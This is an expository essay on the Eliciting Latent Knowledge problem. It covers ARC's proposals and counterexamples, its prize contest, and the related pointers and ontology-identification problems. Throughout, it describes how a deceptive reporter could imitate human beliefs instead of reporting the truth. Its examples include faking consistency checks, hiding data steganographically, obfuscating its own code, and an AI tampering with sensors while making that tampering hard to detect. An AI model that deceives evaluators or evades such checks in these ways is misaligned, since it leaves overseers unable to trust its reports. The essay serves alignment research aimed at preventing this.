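A direct translator is specific to one predictor's variables. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which works only if those two variables represent what the translator assumes. It relies on similar assumptions for every other human concept, so many changes to the predictor would turn its answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the variables for the two parts of the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that stores video in the same way.

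Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with. Roughly, a reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person, given the predicted video.

A preference for simple reporters fails when the translator is large. But the translator, combined with the human model, provides a good deal of information about the predictor. Its parameters could therefore both define the reporter and help describe the predictor. The predictor and translator together might then take fewer parameters than the predictor and simulator together.

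Nobody can count all the predictors that suit a reporter, so the sample code estimates how hard it is to find one. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to search for the simplest alternative that still gives plausible answers with the same reporter. Leaving out a term for small inconsistencies, the penalty is

size of reporter + size of real predictor − size of simplest alternative.

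Suppose the predictor takes 1,000,000 units to describe, the translator 200,000 and the simulator 50,000. A plain complexity penalty would select the simulator. But suppose also that a predictor needs at least 190,000 units to work with the translator, because it must contain everything the translator uses, and only 5,000 to work with the simulator. The translator's penalty is then 200,000 + (1,000,000 − 190,000) = 1,010,000, and the simulator's is 50,000 + (1,000,000 − 5,000) = 1,045,000, so training favours the translator.

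In the search for an alternative, the simplest predictor that gives plausible answers may be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. To exclude it, the trainers would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is from one moment to the next. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search so difficult that gradient descent finds no simpler alternative. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter helps to describe each small step of the predictor's training, rather than the finished predictor.

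The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that stores a description of the real predictor. Before answering a question, it checks a random detail of the predictor against the description. If the detail matches, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it produces nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, and the check takes very little computation. Its only disadvantage is the storage it needs, so whether the counterexample works depends on the length of the description.

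| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor takes 1,000,000 units | Penalty if the predictor takes 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,010,000 | at least 200,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,045,000 | at most 51,000 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 1,050,000 | 51,000 |

With the simple predictor, the translator's parameters can save at most 1,000 units, which is less than the translator's own size. But a predictor with a short description can be enormous and need a long translator. For example, a model of low-level physics applies the same few laws to every atom, and the rules of the Game of Life are equally short for a grid of any size.

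Besides the laws, a real predictor would also have to know which starting conditions are likely, for example that rooms often contain people. This knowledge includes everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, because they expect the predictor's knowledge of people to help the simulator as much as the translator, but they don't consider the question fully settled. They also think the reporter is usually much less complex than the predictor, and in that case they see "significant promise" in the penalty. The counterexample shows the penalty can fail, but it relies on a kind of predictor they consider atypical.

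Christiano and colleagues have a further idea for the atypical case. If the predictor is simple, a description of the translator ought to be compressible too. Suppose the predictor reasons about quarks. The reporter could specify only that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, without specifying which configurations qualify. A search would then find a function of the predictor's variables that fits these facts. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds would be used to test the result. But a function that computes when people *believe* they are looking at a diamond may also fit the facts. Someone would have to describe a family of functions that excludes it, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether such a family exists.

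Two entrants in a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022 tried to repair the original penalty. Deleting the memorizing reporter's check turns it into an ordinary human simulator, so they proposed penalizing any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. ARC answered with an obfuscated reporter, whose code is so scrambled that removing the check is as hard as training a new simulator. Scrambling makes the reporter somewhat larger, but it is still simpler than a translator if translation is complicated enough.

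### Suspicious patterns across inputs

A human simulator handles each input separately and gives the answer that will convince a person, so its answers to different inputs may be inconsistent. For example, two plans might involve nearly identical actions and produce nearly identical video, but a person can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only when it is visible is probably imitating people.

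Christiano and colleagues compare such checks to a result in complexity theory, in which a weak computer questions a powerful but untrustworthy "prover" to check claims it could not verify alone. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to every question, which limits what the weak computer can learn. Two provers that can't communicate don't know what the other was asked, so keeping a false story consistent becomes far harder. Trainers might get a similar advantage by comparing a reporter's answers on randomly chosen inputs, so that answering honestly would take less computation than keeping up a false story.

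An example shows what trainers might look for. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Across a large set of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases.

Some sequences share a harmless-looking property, X, such as the repeated memory access that can make the camera fail. The predictor has learned this effect, so given X it assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to successful defence. A person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't understand its significance and assigns 1% to each. The predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50%, while the person's is 2%. The person can tell from this gap that X helps either to protect the diamond or to fake its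 safety, but not which.

Suppose a reporter describes what happened in each of 10,000 forecasts with X. The simulator starts from the predicted video. In about 5,000 forecasts the theft is visible, so the simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. In the other 5,000 the diamond looks safe, and a person would conclude that either the vault stopped the robber or something interfered with the camera. The person considered these equally likely beforehand, so they now give each a probability of about 50%. Over all the forecasts, the simulator reports tampering 50% × 50% = 25% of the time and a safe diamond another 25%.

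The reporter hardly ever reports both events, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the person regards them as independent, each with a 1% chance, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and the chance of at least one is 0.0199. After a reassuring video, the probability of both is therefore 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%, which is 25 of the 5,000 reassuring forecasts. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for all forecasts with X, though on this calculation it should be half that. Both figures are far below the 6% expected if two independent events each happened 25% of the time.

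The direct translator reads the events from the predictor's model rather than inferring them from the video. In this example the events are independent in that model, so they coincide as often as independent events should.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25 | 625 |
| Direct translator | 4,900 | 100 | 49 | 49 |

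Trainers could detect the difference without understanding how X works. They would ask the reporter about four properties in many forecasts: whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. From the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations, they could tell whether people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. If people do, trainers would penalize a negative correlation between tampering and safety. If people overestimate it, the simulator's error goes the other way, and trainers would penalize a positive correlation.

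Real events would rarely be independent. The vault might have the resources to stop the robber or to tamper with the camera, but not both. In that case, even an honest reporter would show a negative correlation. The simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. The check therefore favors the translator but does not guarantee it a perfect score.

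### How a reporter could fake consistency

A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the suspicious correlations. In the example, it could report tampering in 2,929 of the 10,000 forecasts and a safe diamond in 2,929, including 858 where it reports both. It would then report at least one of the two in each of the 5,000 reassuring forecasts, so its answers would fit the video. They would also pass the check, since two independent events with these frequencies would coincide in about 858 forecasts. But the reporter would call the diamond safe in 2,929 forecasts, whereas the predictor's estimate is about 100.

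To do this in general, the reporter would search for triples of properties like X, tampering and safety, where the first holds for the current input and imitating people would produce a telltale correlation between the other two. It would then adjust its answers to remove the correlation without changing what they imply about the video. Each adjustment moves the answers further from what a person would say, so it improves the reporter's score only if the consistency penalty falls by more than the answer loss rises. The reporter could overcorrect and appear more consistent than the direct translator, because the human model contains real errors, so honest answers will sometimes conflict with it. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem makes such penalties unworkable.

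Most of this work depends only on the human model, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. The exception is finding out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs where X holds, but that would take enough computation to make an honest reporter competitive again.

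An intermediate model would avoid most of that computation. Suppose the human model has size *N*, the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, and a model of size 2*N* predicts somewhat better than people. Where the intermediate model disagrees with people, it is probably right, so the reporter can use it to find people's errors. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths as much compute as one run of the predictor. A direct translator that has to examine even a thousandth of the predictor's variables would be much slower.

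Christiano and colleagues also have a general reason to suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If no false story could pass the checks, consistency alone would establish the truth, but people choose between consistent stories partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they have only sketched the cheating reporter. To show that it defeats a particular check, they would have to write out both the reporter and the check, then confirm that the reporter gets a low penalty.

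### More sensors and new experiments

Researchers outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon suggested alternatives, many of which gathered more evidence instead of penalizing the reporter's structure. In ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano discusses ideas from David Dalrymple (Davidad), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell.

One idea was to install extra sensors that the predictor is not trained to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the data. But the reporter might learn to predict those readings too. A capable AI might notice the sensors or guess their positions from the owner's past behaviour. Simulating a person who sees more readings may also not require much more computation.

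Trainers could instead teach a model to predict what any described sensor would show, and then ask about sensors that nobody has built. But all its training examples would come from real sensors, so if it could tell that a described sensor did not exist, it might infer only that something odd had happened to the data. Even a sensible answer might not help. An AI that looks for sensors and tampers with them would have tampered with that one too, so the correct prediction would be the false reading.

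Another idea was to have an AI design an experiment to reveal any tampering after it happens. This fails if the tampering also affects the equipment used to run the experiment or record its results. An AI free to propose any experiment could also propose one that tampers with an untouched vault, then present the result as evidence of earlier tampering. Trainers might hope to recognize existing tampering by how few steps it takes to expose, but in Christiano's example, tampering that takes 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A 200-step attempt takes only 10 steps to undo, whereas a 3,100-step attempt takes 300. Tampering from scratch would take fewer than 300 steps, so the most thorough tampering would be the hardest to recognize this way.

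The last idea was that plans for hidden tampering may resemble plans for visible tampering. An AI that can make the camera show a normal room could presumably make it show something impossible by changing a few actions. Christiano replies that some plans may be too brittle to alter in this way. As an extreme case, he imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing even one of those actions would cut the power and prevent the tampering, so there would be no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

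Christiano claims that these failures are possible, not that they are likely. Several require an AI that has already gained extensive control over its surroundings, so they are little evidence of how well extra sensors would work against a weaker AI.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered anyone $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples already published, including Christiano's replies. An entry could win without solving ELK if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

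According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and eight of them shared $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000.

Many entrants wanted to reward informative answers. The human simulator gives the same answer in two worlds with identical video, so the simplest version of this idea rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. But a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find compatible with the video.

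The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding answers that another AI could use, most often to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. In the version by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the predictor itself has to rely on the reporter's output to make its forecasts. They argue that a human simulator would lose more of the predictor's knowledge than a direct translator would.

ARC's counterexample was steganography, hiding information in an innocent-looking message. A reporter could encode useful data in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode data in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Trainers could exclude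 questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle many relevant questions, including whether tampering has occurred. ARC acknowledged that efficient encoding of this kind was an additional pessimistic assumption, so it gave these entries prizes.

Marks proposed penalizing abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, however, trainers need to know when two situations are similar, and they may not be able to judge this from the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes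 its state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

Other entrants restricted what the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which of the predictor's variables to read, it can take much the same shortcut as in the robber example. If the trainers choose a fixed set, the relevant facts may be stored in different variables for different inputs. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant, proposed compressing the predictor's state so that the reporter could still use it to answer questions but could no longer tell what the camera would show. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that simulates a person and stores only that person's conclusions. ARC wasn't sure that such a compressor was computationally feasible and conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

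Abram Demski suggested testing the reporter by intervening on the predictor's state. Trainers would find the smallest change that altered one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later parts of the computation, and check whether the other answers were still plausible. But a reporter could reserve one small part of the state as a signal. The smallest change would then be to write "suppose the diamond is gone" into that part, and the reporter would give the answers a person would give if told to suppose this.

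Several winners proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors and penalizing large changes from each reporter to the next. Translation might be the simplest strategy for the first, weak predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. ARC compared this with the common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. In ARC's counterexample, a predictor that has modelled the Game of Life as moving objects starts to model individual cells as well. Even if the cell model has little influence at first, the reporter needs an entirely new translation for it, and adding a human simulator may be simpler.

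ARC described families of proposals that covered about 90% of the entries, and gave a counterexample to each family. It announced no solution. An entry could win a prize just by requiring a new counterexample, so the number of prizes doesn't show how close anyone came to a solution. ARC also admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

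Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much they converged. This suggests that ARC had not overlooked a simple solution. It is weaker evidence that the problem is fundamentally hard, because the entrants had all read the same report and had only a few weeks. Some counterexamples needed only a small, simple human simulator, while others needed efficient hidden codes or a predictor that abruptly adopts a new way of modelling the world. Nobody showed that one realistic predictor would have all these properties.

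## Whether the narrower problem is the original one renamed

After all the penalties and contest entries, the problem is still how to make training produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator, as it was when the vault's owner first attached a reporter to the predictor. A reader might suspect that the argument by elimination made no progress and that "ontology identification" is just another name for ELK.

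### The case that only the name changed

The premises for this charge come from Christiano and colleagues themselves. When imitative generalization, their last attempt to get better labels, ran into ontology mismatch, they wrote that this "does effectively bring us back to square one". People can still label only the easy cases, and an ordinary search might still find either the direct translator or the human simulator.

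The problem also has older names. Christiano and colleagues say that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already discussed essentially the same counterexample, which they consider the central difficulty of both ELK and ontology identification. They also call the older pointers problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification.

John Wentworth described that problem in *The Pointers Problem*. In his example, an AI tries to learn what somebody values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. The person therefore ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the world without it if they knew. Human values depend on latent variables, the parts of a person's world model that they infer rather than observe. The pointers problem is to find which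 functions of the AI's variables, if any, correspond to these latent variables.

The objection, then, is that the reduction is circular, because ELK is reduced to ontology identification, ontology identification is the pointers problem, and the pointers problem is about getting at facts the pictures don't show, which is the problem ELK started with.

The equivalence with the pointers problem shows that ARC's narrower problem is an old one, but not that it is as broad as ELK, which also covers predictors that learn or plan while they run. The equivalence is also loose. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a later essay, describes a cluster of related issues and notes that different people treat different ones as primary. Wentworth's example doesn't require unfamiliar concepts, since the AI and the person may mean exactly the same thing by "genocide" and the person has just seen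 too little. Whether the AI has any variables that correspond to the person's is a separate question.

Christiano and colleagues also qualify the "square one" remark in a footnote. They explain that "human simulator" now means a reporter that makes the best inference it can in the best model people could understand, and that they keep the old name for convenience. The situation resembles the original one, but the bad reporter is much better informed, so many cases that would have exposed the first simulator would not expose this one.

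### What the elimination added

At the start, the owner could reasonably hope that enough easy questions, or cleverer labels, would produce an honest reporter. A builder who accepts the counterexamples to those approaches has to look at how the reporter works as well as what it answers. This changes which proposals are worth considering but doesn't make any of them succeed.

The elimination also showed that a successful form of debate or amplification would not automatically solve ELK. Christiano and colleagues think this is useful to know even if nobody solves ELK, because it helps show how far to trust such methods. In particular, it helps identify when it is unsafe to train a system on its final results alone, without breaking the task into steps that people can check.

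Using two explicit models of the world also makes the desired behaviour more definite. The general statement of ELK requires a model that never gives an answer it clearly "knows" is worse than another, and leaves people to judge what it "knows". Christiano had already described the behaviour more precisely in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an essay that preceded the ARC report. Let *c* be a map from each course of events in the AI's model to the corresponding one in the human model. The intended reporter infers what happened using the AI's model, applies *c*, and answers from the result. The human simulator in effect uses a different map, *c\**, which takes a course of events in the AI's model, works out what the camera would show, and returns what a person would infer from that.

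Suppose the AI's model contains one situation in which a cat is in the room and another in which somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map *c* sends the real cat to "real cat" and the hacked camera to "hacked camera", whereas *c\** sends both to "real cat". Choosing a reporter then means choosing between these two maps. This problem is clearer than the question of what a neural network knows, but it assumes that the right map exists.

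The Game of Life is also a small test case in which one can write both reporters as short programs. One can show that a proposal fails there without arguing about what counts as knowledge.

ARC makes modest claims for its work. Christiano and colleagues list their main contributions as a more precise discussion of the problem, some possible approaches, and an account of why it seems hard. They give MIRI researchers significant credit for their much earlier interest in the problem. One reader who reviewed the announcement comes close to a friendly version of the renaming charge, saying that people underestimated how old the problem was but praising ARC for presenting it so well.

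ARC's choice of name adds to the confusion. Christiano and colleagues slightly preferred to present the broader problem, ELK, but they acknowledged the argument that it is broad enough to require solving many other difficulties, so ontology identification might be the more productive focus. Choosing between the two implies that they did not regard the names as interchangeable.

They also gave up their first view of where the main difficulty lay. By the end, several of their techniques seemed to favour the translator in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. This is their own assessment, and none of those techniques held up as a complete solution.

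All of this is knowledge about the problem, but learning about a problem doesn't necessarily make it easier or turn it into a different one. A more direct way to test whether ontology mismatch matters is to remove it and see which difficulties remain.

### Feedback fails even when the concepts are shared

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the problem without relying on a mismatch between the model's concepts and the questioner's. In its example, a language model has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks whether it is completely honest, the model says yes. This could happen even with perfect training labels, and even if the model and the questioner had exactly the same concepts.

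Friedl and colleagues make this argument precise with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of variable, one for decisions and one for the reward that training is meant to increase. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the AI has the variable's value when it decides.

In the main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't measured directly. The developers can check an answer about measured rainfall against the data, but they have nothing to check an answer about sunshine against. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The AI may still be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining.

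In this framework, an AI is a rule that selects a way of answering for every possible change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. If the AI's reward depends on the actual wind, a capable AI that learns of the fault will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from other information. Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it always selects the way of answering with the highest expected reward, whatever has changed.

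They also distinguish honesty (giving one's best guess) from truthfulness (being right), using the example of two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. The other has linesmen who are always right, but believes they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest but wrong, the first because of missing information and the second because of a false model of the situation.

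Friedl and colleagues prove that an AI's honest ways of answering are exactly the truthful ones when its observations are enough to determine the answer and it is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an AI that performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes must have learned a nearly accurate causal model. This seems to mean that developers could produce honesty by rewarding correct answers, but two further theorems show what can go wrong when an evaluator gives the rewards.

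By Theorem 5.1, if training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable AI will be an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and programs in a certain style are correct 30% of the time but look correct to the engineer 80% of the time. The honest answer about such a program is "faulty", but "correct" matches the engineer's label 80% of the time, so an AI that maximises its reward will answer "correct".

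Random slips need not have this effect. Suppose the engineer ticks the wrong box at random in one case out of ten, and the AI is 95% sure that a program is correct. The engineer will label it correct with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so "correct" is still both the best answer and the honest one.

Theorem 5.1 relies on the result by Richens and Everitt, so it has the same conditions. It holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward where the best way of answering depends on the circumstances and where the answer affects nothing else that determines the reward. The last condition fits the case of a weather reporter better than the case of the vault, where the search procedure uses the reporter's answers to decide what to do.

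Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who errs only outside training, and it does not need those conditions. It assumes that the training strategy is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any AI that performs optimally in training.

1. Take two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same ways of answering are optimal for both goals.
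3. An AI that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere is therefore optimal in training.
4. An indifferent strategy may produce that AI, which will give the wrong answer where the evaluator is wrong.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, so the theorem is not an independent reason to expect dishonest AIs. It matters for the renaming charge because training does not rule out the simulator even though the AI and its developers share the same variables. Training on a fallible evaluator's judgements can therefore fail without a mismatch.

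ARC's elimination fits this result, except at its last step. Labels from an operator, with or without AI assistants, could fail even if the predictor had no unfamiliar concepts. But if the model found by imitative generalization used familiar variables, and people with AI assistants could reason with it as well as the predictor does, they could correctly label any case that the predictor understood from the same evidence, and would no longer make the mistake that Theorem 5.2 requires. So ARC needs ontology mismatch to reject its most ambitious data strategy, assuming, generously, that imitative generalization otherwise works.

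### Do the penalties fail without a mismatch?

Besides training a reporter on labels, developers can penalise it for its size or running time. A simplicity penalty should work much better if the AI and the human share variables. This is an inference from ARC's premises, and nobody has proved it.

If the predictor already has a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, the map *c* changes nothing, and the direct translator only has to find that variable and copy its value. Picking out one variable among a trillion takes about 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. If the predictor had a trillion times as many variables, picking one out would take about 80 bits. A translator for 5,000 concepts would need about 200,000 bits in the smaller predictor and 400,000 in the larger one. A simulator with its own model of human reasoning would probably need far more.

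ARC's counterexample to the simplicity penalty relied on the translator growing with the predictor until it was larger than the simulator. With shared variables, the translator grows extremely slowly, so the counterexample is no longer convincing. The translator should also be fast, since it looks up a value the predictor has already computed.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. They consider the hard cases to be those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, and the worst to be those in which that function takes longer to describe than the predictor itself. A reporter can then easily "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find. On this account, the mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's makes the honest reporter complex.

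The strongest objection is that the simulator may be just as simple as the honest reporter if it reuses the predictor's own model of people. Christiano considered this case before the ARC report, in another essay called *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A good enough model of the world includes the training process itself, so the simulator only has to point to the part that represents what people will put into the training data. The honest reporter needs rules that connect the model to the whole of natural language. As an illustration, Christiano assumes that these rules take 10,000 bits and that pointing to the training data takes 1,000.

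Shared variables don't remove this disadvantage, because somebody still has to specify which variable each word refers to. For a single question, the translator and the simulator might each need one 40-bit pointer, one to the diamond and the other to what the labeller will say about it. For 5,000 concepts, the translator might need 5,000 pointers, while the simulator could use the same one for every question. The diagrams Friedl and colleagues use don't require this matching, because every variable has a name that the questioner knows. But the evaluator's verdict is also a variable in these diagrams, so both reporters copy a value and a simplicity penalty barely distinguishes between them.

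This objection applies only if the predictor represents the labeller's opinion in a usable form. A predictor trained to forecast the vault's camera footage might model thieves in detail without computing what a particular person would say about the diamond. The reporter would then have to run the predictor's model of people on a new question, which takes more code and time. In a domain without people, the predictor would have no such model to reuse. With shared variables, the simplicity penalty should therefore favour the translator over a simulator that has to model people from scratch, but may not favour it over one that can reuse an existing model.

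### A method that works for one case and not the other

We can test whether the narrower problem is only the original one renamed by looking at Christiano's proposal for the case in which the reporter borrows the predictor's model of people. This is a better test than comparing the names. If ontology mismatch were only a new description of the same obstacle, a method that overcame the obstacle should also overcome the mismatch.

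*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* proposes offsetting the honest reporter's extra complexity with savings elsewhere. The rules for translating into natural language contain information about how people talk, which the model of people must also contain, so training should not have to learn that information twice.

Suppose the model of the world takes *N* bits, say a trillion. Under an ordinary simplicity penalty, the model and the bad reporter together take *N* + 1,000 bits, while the model and the honest reporter take *N* + 10,000. Christiano's method trains both reporters at once, as two output parts of the same model, in two stages. The first stage specifies half of the model and both output parts, which takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the model, including how people behave, but is limited to versions in which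 the two output parts agree on a set of reliable examples. If people use language correctly in only one of every 2^10,000 possible models of them, this limit reduces the second stage by 10,000 bits, to *N*/2 − 10,000. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the model with only the bad reporter.

The method therefore removes the bad reporter's advantage but gives the honest reporter none. Christiano suggests breaking the tie by adding cases in which a simple labelling process makes mistakes and a more careful one corrects them. He calls the assumptions behind this step "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on joint work with Christiano, identifies many further problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

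The later essay, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, examines what happens to this method when the AI and people have different models of the world. Christiano writes that this problem "feels very similar but may require new ideas to solve". In the earlier case, the bad reporter was simple because it could reuse a model of people that the AI needed anyway. When the world models differ, the bad reporter may be simpler than the honest one even if the AI has no other use for a model of people.

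Both reporters need the AI's model and an account of how language works. The honest one also needs the map *c*, while the bad one needs the human model. The bad reporter can describe the human model more briefly by using the fact that it and the AI's model predict much the same observations. People may also have arrived at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, in which case specifying a preference for simplicity would be an efficient way to describe it. The map *c*, combined with the AI's model, would largely determine the human model too, but there is no particular reason why specifying *c* should be a short way to do so. A shorter description of the human model may therefore no longer offset the complexity that *c* adds to the honest reporter.

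Christiano was not very confident in this argument. He thought that *c* might turn out to be simple, and recommended working through specific examples. The argument also compares untested methods, since nobody had shown that the two-stage proposal worked even without a mismatch. Still, it is the best evidence against the renaming charge, because it identifies an added difficulty that the mismatch creates and a proposal that could fail because of it. The charge is partly correct, since the choice between an honest reporter and a simulator does not depend on unfamiliar concepts, but the cases with and without a mismatch are different problems if the remedies for one do not work for the other.

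Mismatch also creates a difficulty before anyone chooses a reporter. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty works only because every question names a variable in the AI's model. They acknowledge that mismatch could make even ELK difficult to define, and ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the AI's model corresponded to the variable in the question. They suggest extending their framework to agents with different models of the world, but do not do so.

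## When a correct translation exists and can be recovered

Every strategy so far assumes that the predictor's variables have a correct translation into human concepts, and that training only has to find it. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't explain precisely why the translating functions should exist. They picture translation as two steps, from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the person's concepts, and either step can fail.

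The first link can be too coarse. Suppose the camera never shows the thief again after the theft, so the predictor doesn't track whether the diamond is in the thief's left or right pocket. A person understands the difference, but no function of the predictor's variables can recover it. In an extreme case, the predictor is a table that lists a video for every starting situation and sequence of actions. A function from the table's inputs to "the diamond is gone" might still exist, but it would have to compute the answer from scratch, so it wouldn't be reporting anything the predictor had computed.

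The second link can be incomplete, because in a strange enough situation it may be unsettled whether a human concept applies. ARC avoids this difficulty by restricting itself to plain questions. Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical account of the two links might lead to a solution, though they aren't sure a solution requires one.

Even if the right translation exists, the cases that people can label have to be enough to pick it out.

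### Extending a concept one case at a time

In February 2022, researchers answered ARC's request for feedback with an argument that no automatic method could recover human concepts from easy cases and also guarantee safety. They began by supposing that such a method exists. It takes a predictor and a set of easy cases, which people can recognise and label without error, and returns a reporter for one yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter must meet two conditions:

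- It is conservative, meaning that it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It is helpful, meaning that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A reporter that always answers "no" is conservative, and one that answers at random will eventually say "yes" to something new. The argument also assumes a predictor in which some simple function of the intermediate results already meets both conditions. This means a translation exists, and the only question is whether a method could find it.

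Such a method could extend its own training data:

1. Train a predictor and use the method to obtain a reporter.
2. Add the new cases in which the reporter answers "yes" to the easy set. These labels are correct because the reporter is conservative.
3. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and apply the method to the larger set.
4. Keep all the reporters, and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. If none of them ever says "yes" wrongly, neither does the group.

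Suppose there are 1,000 cases. People can label 900 of them, and the true answer is "yes" in 60 of the other 100. Even if each round settles only one new case, the group will answer all 1,000 correctly after 60 rounds. With infinitely many cases, nobody has shown that the process finishes. But if it can stop only when no improvement is possible, any classifier it stops at must be perfect.

The argument's proponents found this hard to believe. When people meet something unfamiliar, they often have to revise their concepts, and how they do so depends on what they want. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, but then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified the pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A perfect classifier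 would have to make every such choice correctly. Its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where it would have learned what people value.

Their clearest example is a plan for robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work normally, but it starves within days. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog can't digest any food on Earth. An owner who didn't know about the mirroring would find nothing wrong, even in an autopsy. Yet rotating the dog does it no harm, and mirroring a diamond changes nothing that people value in it. The proponents argue that a system has to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which of these changes matter. They argue that a cautious system that refuses to extend a concept too far needs the same knowledge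 to decide where to stop.

The dog example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Starvation is an ordinary fact, and a predictor run a week ahead would forecast it. The proponents acknowledge that asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would expose the plan, but they worry about an owner who asks only whether the dog is healthy. That danger is real, but it comes from the choice of questions, which an honest reporter was never meant to make.

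### Where the argument may fail

The argument assumes that every case has a true answer. One reader replied that a reporter can be useful without this assumption. It could answer the easy cases and some of the hard but clear ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner looking for a clear "yes" would then avoid any plan that takes the diamond apart and reassembles it, and nobody would have to decide whether the result was the same diamond.

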